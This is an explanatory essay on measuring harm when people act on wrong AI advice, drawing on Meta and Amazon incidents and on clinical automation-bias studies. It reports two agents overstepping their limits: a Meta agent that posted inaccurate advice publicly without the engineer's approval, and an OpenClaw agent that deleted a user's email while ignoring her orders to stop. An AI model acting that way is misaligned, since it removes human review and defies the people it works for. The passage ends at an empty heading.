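# Measuring harms that pass through humans who act on AI advice

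## How advice becomes harm, and why tests miss it

An AI system can cause harm by giving wrong advice that a person then carries out. This problem appeared early in medicine, where hospital software has given doctors warnings and recommendations for decades, and researchers have measured how often professionals follow the bad ones. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps and can act through tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can damage a computer network by running the wrong commands itself or by giving them to an engineer who runs them.

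The second of these happened at Meta in March 2026. The Information first reported it, using internal communications and an incident report, and The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) added the company's reply. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it, expecting a private answer. The agent instead posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and the answer was inaccurate. An employee followed it, and according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this was the same employee who had posted the question. Meta staff could then access company and user data they were not authorised to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

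Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could have posted the same bad advice. "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," she told The Verge. She said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer carried a disclaimer and the employee's own reply in the thread acknowledged it, and that an engineer who knew better or ran other checks would have avoided the trouble. The Verge objected that a human might have tested further before sharing the answer. Clayton's argument and The Verge's objection both depend on how often the agent is wrong compared with a colleague and how readily staff act on advice from each, which a single incident cannot show.

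### Direct and indirect harm

*Direct harm* results from an action the AI system carried out itself. *Indirect harm* results when a person acts, or fails to act, because of what an AI system told them. Meta had seen a case of direct harm only a month earlier. Landymore recounts in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* how Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at the company, gave an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw control of her computer, and it deleted email from her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. The agent did this damage itself, whereas the harm in the forum case came about through another person's decision.

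The forum case involved a direct action as well as advice, because the agent posted its answer without approval. That took away the engineer's chance to read the answer first and catch the mistake. But the post itself exposed no data; the exposure came from a change an employee made by following the advice. Public registers of AI incidents can leave out the employee's role. The explanation that the OECD's monitor generated with AI for *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* attributes the breach to systems "autonomously acting without authorization" and never mentions the employee. Anyone counting harms from that register would probably classify the case as direct. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) does include the employee. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, described the case better in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from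 an AI agent*, where he said the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output".

A similar case came to light the same month at Amazon. In a statement disputing press coverage of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. How much AI contributed to the outages overall is disputed. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon called its case a user error, much as Meta had pointed to its engineer. In medicine, arguments over who is at fault for following a computer's advice go back to the 1970s.

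In both companies the person meant well. People who ask an AI system to help them do harm are a different case, because there the danger comes from correct advice.

### The links of the chain

Indirect harm occurs when a system gives advice, the advice is wrong, the person follows it, and damage results. Any of these steps can fail to occur separately from the others, and each needs a different measurement, as does the severity of the damage.

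The first question is whether the advice is wrong. The Amazon tool was wrong because its source was out of date, so a test that supplied it with current documents would have missed the error. In other cases, it is hard to say what "wrong" means. *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an experiment on pension choices published in August 2026, found that two leading AI models given identical information made substantively different recommendations. Recommending a drug that will kill the patient is wrong by any standard, but whether an aggressive portfolio is wrong depends on the person's goals and tolerance for risk. An evaluator has to set that standard before counting wrong recommendations.

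Studies differ a good deal on whether people follow advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 employed South Korean adults chose a portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. They moved only part of the way towards the advice, combining it with their own prior judgement. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio beat the recommendation revised just as much as the others, but less in the direction of the advice. Because people sometimes follow advice only in part, a yes-or-no count would hide how far they moved towards it.

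Advice does not always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked them how they would split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity, with the split binding if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The final sample of 572 people preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. This seems to conflict with evidence cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Both findings may be right, since the topics differ. But the lottery study observed decisions with real money at stake, which is more useful for measuring harm than people's own reports of what they did.

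None of these studies isolates wrong advice, which is the case that matters here. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment on moral advice in which people seldom adopted recommendations that came with bad justifications. People will follow wrong advice less than advice in general if its errors are often easy to spot, but they may follow it just as much if it reads as fluently as the rest.

Whether a mistake causes damage is a further link in the chain, because other safeguards may stop it. Engadget noted that Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues behind the breach, which suggests that the bad advice was not sufficient by itself. Amazon likewise conceded that its systems had let a user's error spread more widely than they should have. Severity also depends on which harm is counted. Meta's incident ranks near the top of the company's scale if the harm is the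 exposure of data, but much lower if it is the misuse of that data, because a source told The Information that there was no evidence of anyone taking advantage of the access.

For a single kind of task, the chain can be written as a product:

expected indirect harm per answer = P(wrong) × P(followed, given wrong) × P(damage, given wrong and followed) × average severity of the damage

As an invented example, suppose an agent answers 1,000 technical questions and gets 50 wrong. Engineers carry out 20 of the 50 wrong answers, and 4 of those 20 cause outages, with an average loss of ten hours of work each. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.04 hours per answer, or 40 hours in total. Now suppose a better model gets only 25 answers wrong, but the engineers are so impressed by it that they check less carefully and carry out 20 of the 25. Accuracy has risen from 95 to 97.5 per cent, but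 at the same outage rate the expected harm is still 40 hours.

An accuracy test would record only the improvement. A test of the agent's conduct would also miss the harm, because such tests seldom count what the user does. For instance, the 0-to-100 scale in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) grades only the agent's harmful behaviour.

The product covers wrong advice that a person acts on. It needs a small change to cover harm from silence, where the system fails to give a warning it should have given, and the person takes the silence as reassurance and does not check.

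### Why medicine has the best data

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, readings of images or recommendations about a particular patient. Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to treat a chest infection in a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software detects the conflict and shows a warning. The doctor can withdraw the order, or keep it and enter a reason, such as that the "allergy" was an upset stomach twenty years ago.

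*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) explains that these systems generally match one patient's characteristics against a store of medical knowledge, often a set of if-then rules, and present the result to a clinician, who decides. Newer systems replace the hand-written rules with machine learning. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, gives examples of the software's tasks, including predicting a patient's risk of heart trouble, proposing a specific antibiotic and listing possible diagnoses.

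Indirect harm is easier to measure in this setting than on a company forum because software logs the recommendations and the responses to them in bulk. Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat* reports on a study of more than 157,000 alerts, raised across more than two million medical orders from 1,718 outpatient providers in the Boston area. Nobody has published anything comparable for the advice that engineers take from agents, and the Meta case became public because journalists saw internal papers.

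Researchers can also often establish the correct answer. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) wrote nine patient scenarios with the help of doctors and pharmacists. Each scenario included exactly one drug that the patient should not receive under any circumstances. A clinical pharmacist graded one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. With materials like these, researchers know which recommendations are wrong and have a severity grade for each before the study begins.

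Hospitals also record injuries, so *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US evidence review, could ask whether decision support reduces adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) as well as medication errors. For computerised ordering with drug-related decision support, it rated the evidence as moderate for errors and low for injuries. Even in medicine, then, the evidence is weaker for the final harm than for the errors that can lead to it, because errors are common and easy to see, while injuries are rarer and have many causes.

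### Automation bias, commission, omission and override

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own searching and checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the usual formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a prescriber shows automation bias if they see no warning on the screen and never open the drug reference one click away.

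Checking does not always stop people from following wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". This is a reason to be cautious about Clayton's remark that further checks would have prevented the Meta incident, though they might have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

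The bias produces two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is a mistake made by following wrong advice, as the employee at Meta did. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of the cases, and some patients got heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

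A person makes an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the system did not point it out. In Lyell and colleagues' scenarios, the software sometimes raised no alert for the dangerous drug, and a participant who then prescribed it made an omission error.

Whether an error is one of commission or omission depends on whether the system gave wrong advice or none, not on whether the person acted. The participant in the last example made an omission error by prescribing a harmful drug when the system gave no warning. In the same experiment, a commission error consisted of leaving out a safe medicine because a false alert had warned against it. Writers on patient safety also use both terms in an older, broader sense that has nothing to do with software. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counts an excessive dose as an error of commission,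 and a failure to order protection against blood clots after a joint replacement as an error of omission. Figures based on the two senses are not comparable.

An *override* is a person's decision not to do what the system recommended. The doctor who keeps the amoxicillin after learning that the patient was never allergic correctly overrides the alert. Most overrides may well be harmless too. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) states that the vast majority of alerts from drug-ordering systems are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should mostly ignore them. But the same page describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts".

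## Choosing what to count

In a log that records only overrides, the teenager's antibiotic overdose looks the same as the harmless amoxicillin order, because in both cases a doctor went ahead despite a warning. An evaluator who wants to tell them apart must also know whether the warning was right. The two facts together give four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
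| Right advice | The advice helps, or confirms what the person would have done anyway | The person loses the benefit of the advice |
| Wrong advice | The person makes a commission error | The person catches the system's error |

When a person overrides AI advice, evaluators need to record what the person did instead, because the override alone does not show whether the final decision was good. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may choose another drug that works just as well, and one who rejects a wrong recommendation may make a different mistake.

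Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital tries three systems and gets 1,000 recommendations from each.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 720 | 882 | 770 |
| Right advice overridden | 180 | 98 | 130 |
| Wrong advice followed | 60 | 18 | 10 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40 | 2 | 90 |
| Override rate | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| Follow rate on wrong advice | 60% | 90% | 10% |

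Systems A and C are equally accurate, and users override 22 per cent of the recommendations from each. But A's users carry out 60 wrong recommendations and C's users only 10, because C's users are much better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. A hospital that tracked only the override rate would miss this sixfold difference in commission errors.

The follow rate on wrong advice can also be misleading. B's users follow 90 per cent of its wrong recommendations, perhaps because B is so rarely wrong that they have stopped checking. That rate is higher than A's, but B is wrong only 20 times, so its users make 18 commission errors, compared with 60 for A's users.

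The share of overrides that were appropriate is not much help either, because a system that is nearly always right can be expected to have a low share. Reviewers who judged every override would find that 40 of A's 220 were appropriate (18 per cent) but only 2 of B's 100, which makes B look far worse by this measure.

### From outcomes to harm

Each system's total expected indirect harm is its expected harm per answer multiplied by the number of recommendations. Suppose that one in five of the wrong recommendations people follow causes damage, with an average loss of ten hours' work. The expected harm is then 120 hours for system A (1,000 recommendations × 0.1 wrong × 0.6 followed × 0.2 damaging × 10 hours), 36 hours for B and 20 hours for C.

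A matching term covers the right advice that people reject:

expected harm from overriding right advice = recommendations × share right × override rate on right advice × chance of damage × severity

This second kind of harm is usually not indirect harm, since the person acted against the system's advice. An evaluation still needs to count it, because a change that reduces one kind may increase the other. For instance, a banner urging users to distrust the system could lead them to reject more of its advice, both wrong and right.

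The chance of damage is probably lower here, because people who reject good advice often do something else that is acceptable. If it is one in twenty, again at ten hours each, the second term adds 90 hours for A, 49 for B and 65 for C. The totals are then 210 hours for A and 85 each for B and C. B is safer than C if overriding right advice causes damage more than one time in twenty, and C is safer if it causes damage less often than that. Neither the override rate nor the follow rate includes this chance of damage.

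The total for wrong advice is right only if the chance of damage and its severity are estimated from the wrong recommendations that people followed. Suppose 10 of A's 100 wrong recommendations could each cause 100 hours of damage and the other 90 could cause none, for an average of 10 hours. If users catch all ten dangerous recommendations, the wrong advice does no damage, but an evaluator who used the average for all wrong advice would still report 120 hours. It is safer to grade each case separately and add up the harm, using severity grades like those the pharmacist assigned in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

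The table also needs a place for orders that raise no alert, where the prescriber has nothing to follow or override. One solution is to count orders instead of alerts and treat silence as advice to go ahead. If there should have been an alert, a prescriber who goes ahead has followed wrong advice and made an omission error. This choice changes the rates a great deal. If 1,000 orders raise 100 alerts, and prescribers override 50 of them and go ahead whenever there is no alert, the override rate is 50 per cent of alerts but 5 per cent of orders.

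### Errors people would have made anyway

Some of the 60 people who followed A's wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers find out how many by adding a no-advice arm, in which people do the cases without the system. *Excess error* is the error rate with advice minus the error rate on those cases in the no-advice arm. If unaided users err on 30 of the 100 cases that A gets wrong, the excess is 60 − 30 = 30 errors, half the raw count. Both groups must see the same cases, because cases that a model gets wrong may also be harder than average for people.

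Looking only at cases where the system is wrong would make almost any system seem harmful. Suppose also that unaided users would err on 270 of the 900 cases that A gets right, and that every override of correct advice is an error. A's users make 180 errors on those cases, so the advice prevents 90. Over all 1,000 cases, users make 240 errors with the system and 300 without it.

The excess of 30 is also a net figure, so the advice may have misled more than 30 people. At one extreme, everyone who would have erred alone also follows the wrong advice, and the advice has turned 30 correct decisions into errors. At the other, the 30 who would have erred alone are all among the 40 who override the advice, perhaps because an odd recommendation made them look again. The advice has then misled 60 people and rescued 30. The results in the study's two arms would be the same in either case.

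### Counterfactual and causal definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the same problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Survival is 80 per cent with either, but treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2 (10 per cent of all patients) would have survived untreated. The paper argues that doctors prefer treatment 1 and that a comparison of survival rates cannot explain why.

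Their definition measures how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some *default action* instead:

harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

Utility is a number for how good the outcome is for the person. The "max" leaves out cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default, so rescuing one patient cannot cancel out killing another. A separate measure of benefit counts those cases. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the gain in survival over no treatment.

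Richens and colleagues then let the decision-maker penalise harm by subtracting λ × harm from utility, where λ is the extra weight given to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. An evaluator could use the same penalty to compare two advice systems that leave users with the same number of errors, if one of them reaches that number by misleading some users and preventing errors by others.

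The result depends on the default action, and Richens and colleagues leave that choice to whoever asks the question. They suggest a placebo for judging a medicine and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent decision. A no-advice arm makes silence the default. Clayton defended the Meta agent on the grounds that a human could have posted the same bad advice, which makes asking a colleague the default. If people who asked a colleague would have erred on 50 of A's 100 wrong cases, A's excess over the colleague would be 10. Both comparisons are valid, but a company deciding whether to replace its help desk with an agent needs the comparison with a colleague.

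Their paper also uses "direct" and "indirect" harm differently from how they are used here. They call harm indirect if it passes through any intermediate variable, such as a third party's reaction. An agent that crashes a database by filling up a disk could cause indirect harm in that sense, although no person acted on its advice.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a rival account, based on whether the event actually caused the bad outcome. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than a *default utility* (roughly, what the person could reasonably expect) and also worse than what an alternative event would have caused. The test for causation removes the event while allowing some other facts to stay as they actually were.

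They illustrate this with a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died either way, so by a simple counterfactual comparison the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. On that assumption, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

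Wrong advice can cause harm that would have happened without it. Suppose an engineer runs a bad command that an agent recommended, but would have come up with the same command alone. A comparison with the no-advice case therefore shows no harm. Under the causal definition, the advice did harm, because the engineer's own mistake never took place. If all 30 of the users who would have erred alone were in this position, the causal count for System A would be 60, even though the excess is 30.

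Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict in cases like Batman's by extending their definition to ignore selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to choose the paths that give the desired answer.

The two accounts disagree about a drowning soldier, a case Richens and colleagues devised as a counterexample. An officer on the riverbank has a duty to rescue the soldier if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and a second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. According to Richens and colleagues, the officer's decision did no harm, because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The causal definition holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. Under that assumption a rescue would have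 succeeded, so the definition counts the officer's decision as harmful, which Richens and colleagues call a false positive.

An agent could be in the officer's position if it failed to warn an engineer that a backup was faulty, but the only other backup was faulty too, so the data would have been lost even with the warning. The counterfactual answer is the useful one for deciding whether a better agent would have prevented losses, because counting this case as harm would exaggerate what better advice could achieve. The causal answer may be more useful for an inquiry into a single incident, which has to establish which mistake destroyed the data.

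Under either definition, some disputes about harm are over which baseline to use. Beckers and colleagues imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family says a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. More data on follow rates would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the patient was entitled to expect.

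Expectations also matter when a system gives no warning. Both papers discuss someone who decides not to give away a set of golf clubs, which normally harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues add that it may count as harm if the owner is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for his caddy every season. By the same reasoning, software that misses a drug interaction may only fail to help in a clinic that never relied on it, but may do harm in one that dropped its manual check because the software was supposed to catch them. To detect this harm, a study's no-advice arm needs to match the clinic as it was before the software arrived, including the manual check.

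### Measures of reliance

Another way to find out what people would have done alone is to ask them before they see the advice. The participant answers, sees the advice and then answers again. A change from a correct to an incorrect answer is a *negative switch*, and a change in the other direction is a positive one. In a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) used twenty prescribing scenarios to examine how these switches varied with participants' trust, confidence and years of clinical experience.

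Suppose A's users give a first answer in each of the 1,000 cases and get 300 wrong, as the unaided group did. On the 100 cases where A is wrong, 70 of their first answers are correct, and they switch 30 of those to the wrong answer. They also keep the 30 first answers that were already wrong, which agree with A's advice. On the 900 cases where A is right, 270 of their first answers are wrong, and they correct 90. The 90 positive switches minus the 30 negative ones give the net improvement of 60.

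Recording first answers also makes it possible to score the two kinds of mistaken reliance separately:

over-reliance = correct first answers changed to match wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong first answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Over-reliance on A is 30 ÷ 70, or 43 per cent. This is lower than the 60 per cent follow rate because it leaves out people who had already given the same wrong answer before they saw the advice. Under-reliance is 180 ÷ 270, or 67 per cent. A designer who saw only the over-reliance score might try to make users more sceptical, when the users' larger problem is rejecting advice that would have corrected them.

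For answers on a numerical scale, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A doctor who first chooses a dose of 40 mg, sees a recommendation of 80 mg and settles on 60 mg has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully. The measure suits decisions like the South Korean pension choices. It is undefined when the first answer already matches the advice.

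Average weights are a poor measure of harm. Suppose the 80 mg recommendation is wrong and any dose above 70 mg is dangerous. If every doctor moves from 40 to 60 mg, the average weight is 0.5 and no patient gets a dangerous dose. If half the doctors stay at 40 mg and half go to 80 mg, the average is still 0.5, but half the patients get a dangerous dose.

First answers show who changed their mind, so they can narrow the range of 30 to 60 misled users that a separate no-advice arm leaves open. But asking for a first answer changes the task. People who have just committed to an answer may defend it, or may notice a conflict with the advice that they would otherwise have missed. Someone who consults an agent about an unfamiliar server often has no first answer. If resources allow, a study should include a group that sees the advice straight away, so that researchers can check whether giving a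 first answer altered how people responded.

### The rising cost of rejecting good advice

Much of the research on automation bias concerns people who trust a computer too much. As systems improve, trusting them too little does more harm. Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases in a study published in Science in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The tool can ask for more information about a simulated patient, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results come in.

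EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians found it in 36 per cent of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the tool scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

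If physicians with references replaced the tool's diagnosis with their own in 100 randomly chosen complex cases, the tool would have been right in about 83 of them and the physicians in about 36, so there would be 47 fewer correct diagnoses. In 100 emergency cases, there would be 33 fewer. If the tool were only as accurate as the physicians, random overrides would not change the number of correct diagnoses on average. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. Random overrides there would lead to 12 fewer such diagnoses per 100 cases, but the cases were different, so the gap between 12 and 33 does not measure progress.

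Doctors do not override at random, and they may well be good at spotting certain errors. But on the complex cases, a physician with a 36 per cent chance of being right gains by overriding only when the tool's chance has fallen from its average of 83 per cent to below 36. A vague feeling that something is off would rarely justify that much doubt, though knowing that the tool had missed a test result might.

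The study did not measure overrides, so these harms are inferred from how the tool and the physicians performed separately. It compared the tool with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and it used simulated cases, which cannot establish whether patients would do better. A physician who sees the tool's diagnosis and reasoning might also outperform both the tool and a physician working alone. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes, researchers will compare the tool's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. To measure the harm from overrides, the researchers would also need to show some of the physicians the tool's answer and record what those physicians did with it.

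## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong recommendations

Researchers who watch physicians use a diagnostic tool that is usually right will see few wrong recommendations. A tool that errs in one case out of fifty would make about ten errors in 500 cases, probably in unusually hard cases. Researchers therefore often write wrong recommendations themselves, called *seeded errors*, and place them in a study to measure how people respond.

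### How a seeded-error study works

Researchers choose cases with a settled answer and give participants some reason to trust the system. They then insert errors into its advice, have people do the same cases without advice, and score the final decisions. The details of each step can change how often participants appear to follow wrong advice.

In their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues made one drug in each scenario clearly dangerous and all the others safe, so that the correct answers were unambiguous. But flagrant errors are easier to catch than subtle ones, so a study like theirs may underestimate how often people follow subtly wrong recommendations.

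People who have never used a system have little reason to trust it, so a study has to give them one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that began with ten mammograms and a correct suggestion for each, to establish the system's credibility. Lyell and colleagues told participants that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and showed them a video of the alerts working properly. After seeing only correct advice, participants may follow the system more than experienced users would, because they haven't seen it fail. Goddard, in the literature review in her thesis, cites an experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully after training that exposed them to its failures. Warning participants to expect errors may also make them check the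 advice more carefully than they would at work.

The researchers must then decide which cases get wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues randomly assigned scenarios to correct support, incorrect support or none, which kept case difficulty from distorting the comparison. But random assignment also puts errors on easy cases, where a real system might never fail and users would spot the error more easily.

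Dratsch and colleagues gave a wrong suggestion for 12 of the 40 mammograms that followed the first ten. A high error rate like this yields more data on wrong suggestions from each participant, but participants who catch several errors may stop trusting the system. A realistic rate avoids this problem but requires a much larger sample.

The error rate in the no-advice arm depends partly on what researchers tell participants. Lyell and colleagues told these participants that no software was checking the prescriptions and that they should use the drug reference to find errors. This probably made them more vigilant than a doctor with no particular reason to expect a mistake, which would lower the unaided error rate and make wrong advice look more harmful.

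Long use of AI may also change how well people perform without it. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. When working without AI, they found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop. But if the tool did erode their skill, a no-advice arm made up of its current users would have a high error rate, and comparing against it would understate the harm of wrong advice.

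Finally, the researchers score the decision itself. Lyell and colleagues did not count it as an error when a participant kept a drug but cut a harmful dose to a safe one. If they had counted cancelled orders instead, they would have marked that participant wrong.

### Missing alerts and false alerts

Lyell and colleagues recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system, with correct support for three, incorrect support for three and no support for three. Correct support raised an alert only for the dangerous drug. Incorrect support gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, so each scenario with incorrect support tested how students responded to both a missing alert and a false one.

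| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors (missed the dangerous drug) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors (left out a safe drug) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Missing alerts and false alerts did almost equal damage, measured by the share of students' correct decisions that were lost. Students caught the dangerous drug in 50.9 per cent of scenarios without support and in 22.2 per cent when the alert was missing, a loss of 56 per cent of the catches. They prescribed the safe drug in 92.6 per cent of scenarios without support and in 35.7 per cent after a false alert, a loss of 61 per cent. The excess error from incorrect support was 28.7 percentage points for omissions and 56.9 points for commissions, largely because students without support already missed the dangerous drug in almost half of the scenarios, which left fewer correct decisions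 for a missing alert to spoil.

The students made these errors even though the researchers had told them always to check alerts against the drug reference, and to believe the reference if the two disagreed. Checking took a click or two, and they could open the reference from the alert, the medication chart or the ordering screen.

Some students also saw a correct alert and overrode it, often because the drug treated the patient's condition or the patient already took it regularly. These overrides accounted for the 8.3 per cent of omission errors under correct support.

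The experiment also varied the length of the scenarios, from three drugs to eight, and interrupted some students with a dose calculation. Neither change affected automation bias. This is only weak evidence that workload is unimportant, because the long scenarios may not have been much harder. Students without support missed the dangerous drug about as often in short scenarios (45.8 per cent) as in long ones (48.3 per cent).

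### When support stops helping

These figures can be used to calculate how often support could be wrong before prescribers would do better without it. Lyell and colleagues did not make this calculation. With omission and commission errors weighted equally, 100 scenarios would produce:

- without support, 49.1 + 7.4 = 56.5 errors
- with correct support, 8.3 + 5.3 = 13.6 errors
- with incorrect support, 77.8 + 64.3 = 142.1 errors (more than 100, because each scenario allows one error of each kind)

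If q is the share of scenarios with incorrect support, the break-even point is where the mixture produces as many errors as no support:

13.6 × (1 − q) + 142.1 × q = 56.5

q = (56.5 − 13.6) ÷ (142.1 − 13.6) = 42.9 ÷ 128.5 = 0.33

Support therefore stops helping once it is wrong in about a third of scenarios. If it were wrong in 5 per cent, the students would make about 20 errors per 100 scenarios, compared with the 56.5 they made alone.

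The result depends on how the two types of error are weighted. Giving a patient a dangerous drug is often worse than leaving out a safe one, though some patients badly need a drug that is withheld because of a false alert. If an omission error counts five times as much as a commission error, the break-even point rises to 51 per cent.

The break-even point changes even more with the share of orders that contain a real danger. Every scenario in the experiment included a dangerous drug. If only one in ten did, and students responded to alerts and silence as they did in the experiment, correct support would prevent far fewer errors, while false alerts would cause as many as before. With equal weights again, the break-even point would fall to 9 per cent. In a clinic where most prescriptions are safe, false alerts could make support harmful at a much lower failure rate than the experiment suggests.

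The calculation also assumes that people respond in the same way however often the system fails, which is probably false. Users of a system that was wrong in a third of cases would soon learn to doubt it, and would then follow less of its advice, right or wrong. Lyell and colleagues point to the opposite danger in very accurate systems, whose users become worse at noticing the rare failure. The break-even point is therefore a rough guide to what happens with new users, and a hospital should not treat it as a safety threshold.

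### Radiologists and experience

Medical students might be unusually easy to mislead, so it matters that qualified doctors are susceptible too. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the correct category:

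| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Radiologists with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the more experienced radiologists were more accurate, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the mammograms.

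These differences compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they include the loss of useful help as well as the excess error from being misled. In Lyell and colleagues' study, the students' omission error rate was 69.5 points higher with incorrect support than with correct support. Losing the help accounted for 40.8 of those points, which only returned the students to their unaided error rate, and the other 28.7 were excess error. Without a no-advice arm, nobody can divide the radiologists' 37 to 60 points in the same way.

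A smaller study from 2026 did compare radiological readers with and without AI. Sánchez reports that ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases under both conditions while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. This 32-point drop is close to the 28.7-point effect of missing alerts on the medical students, although these readers were professionals.

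The eye tracking showed that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were incorrect, which suggests that the wrong prompts affected how they searched the image and not just how they judged what they found. The study had only ten readers and used cases chosen to contain many AI failures, so it cannot show how large the effect is in ordinary screening. But it does show why a test of AI advice needs cases where the system gives no warning, since a study that seeded only false alarms would miss the harm that occurs in those cases.

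### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

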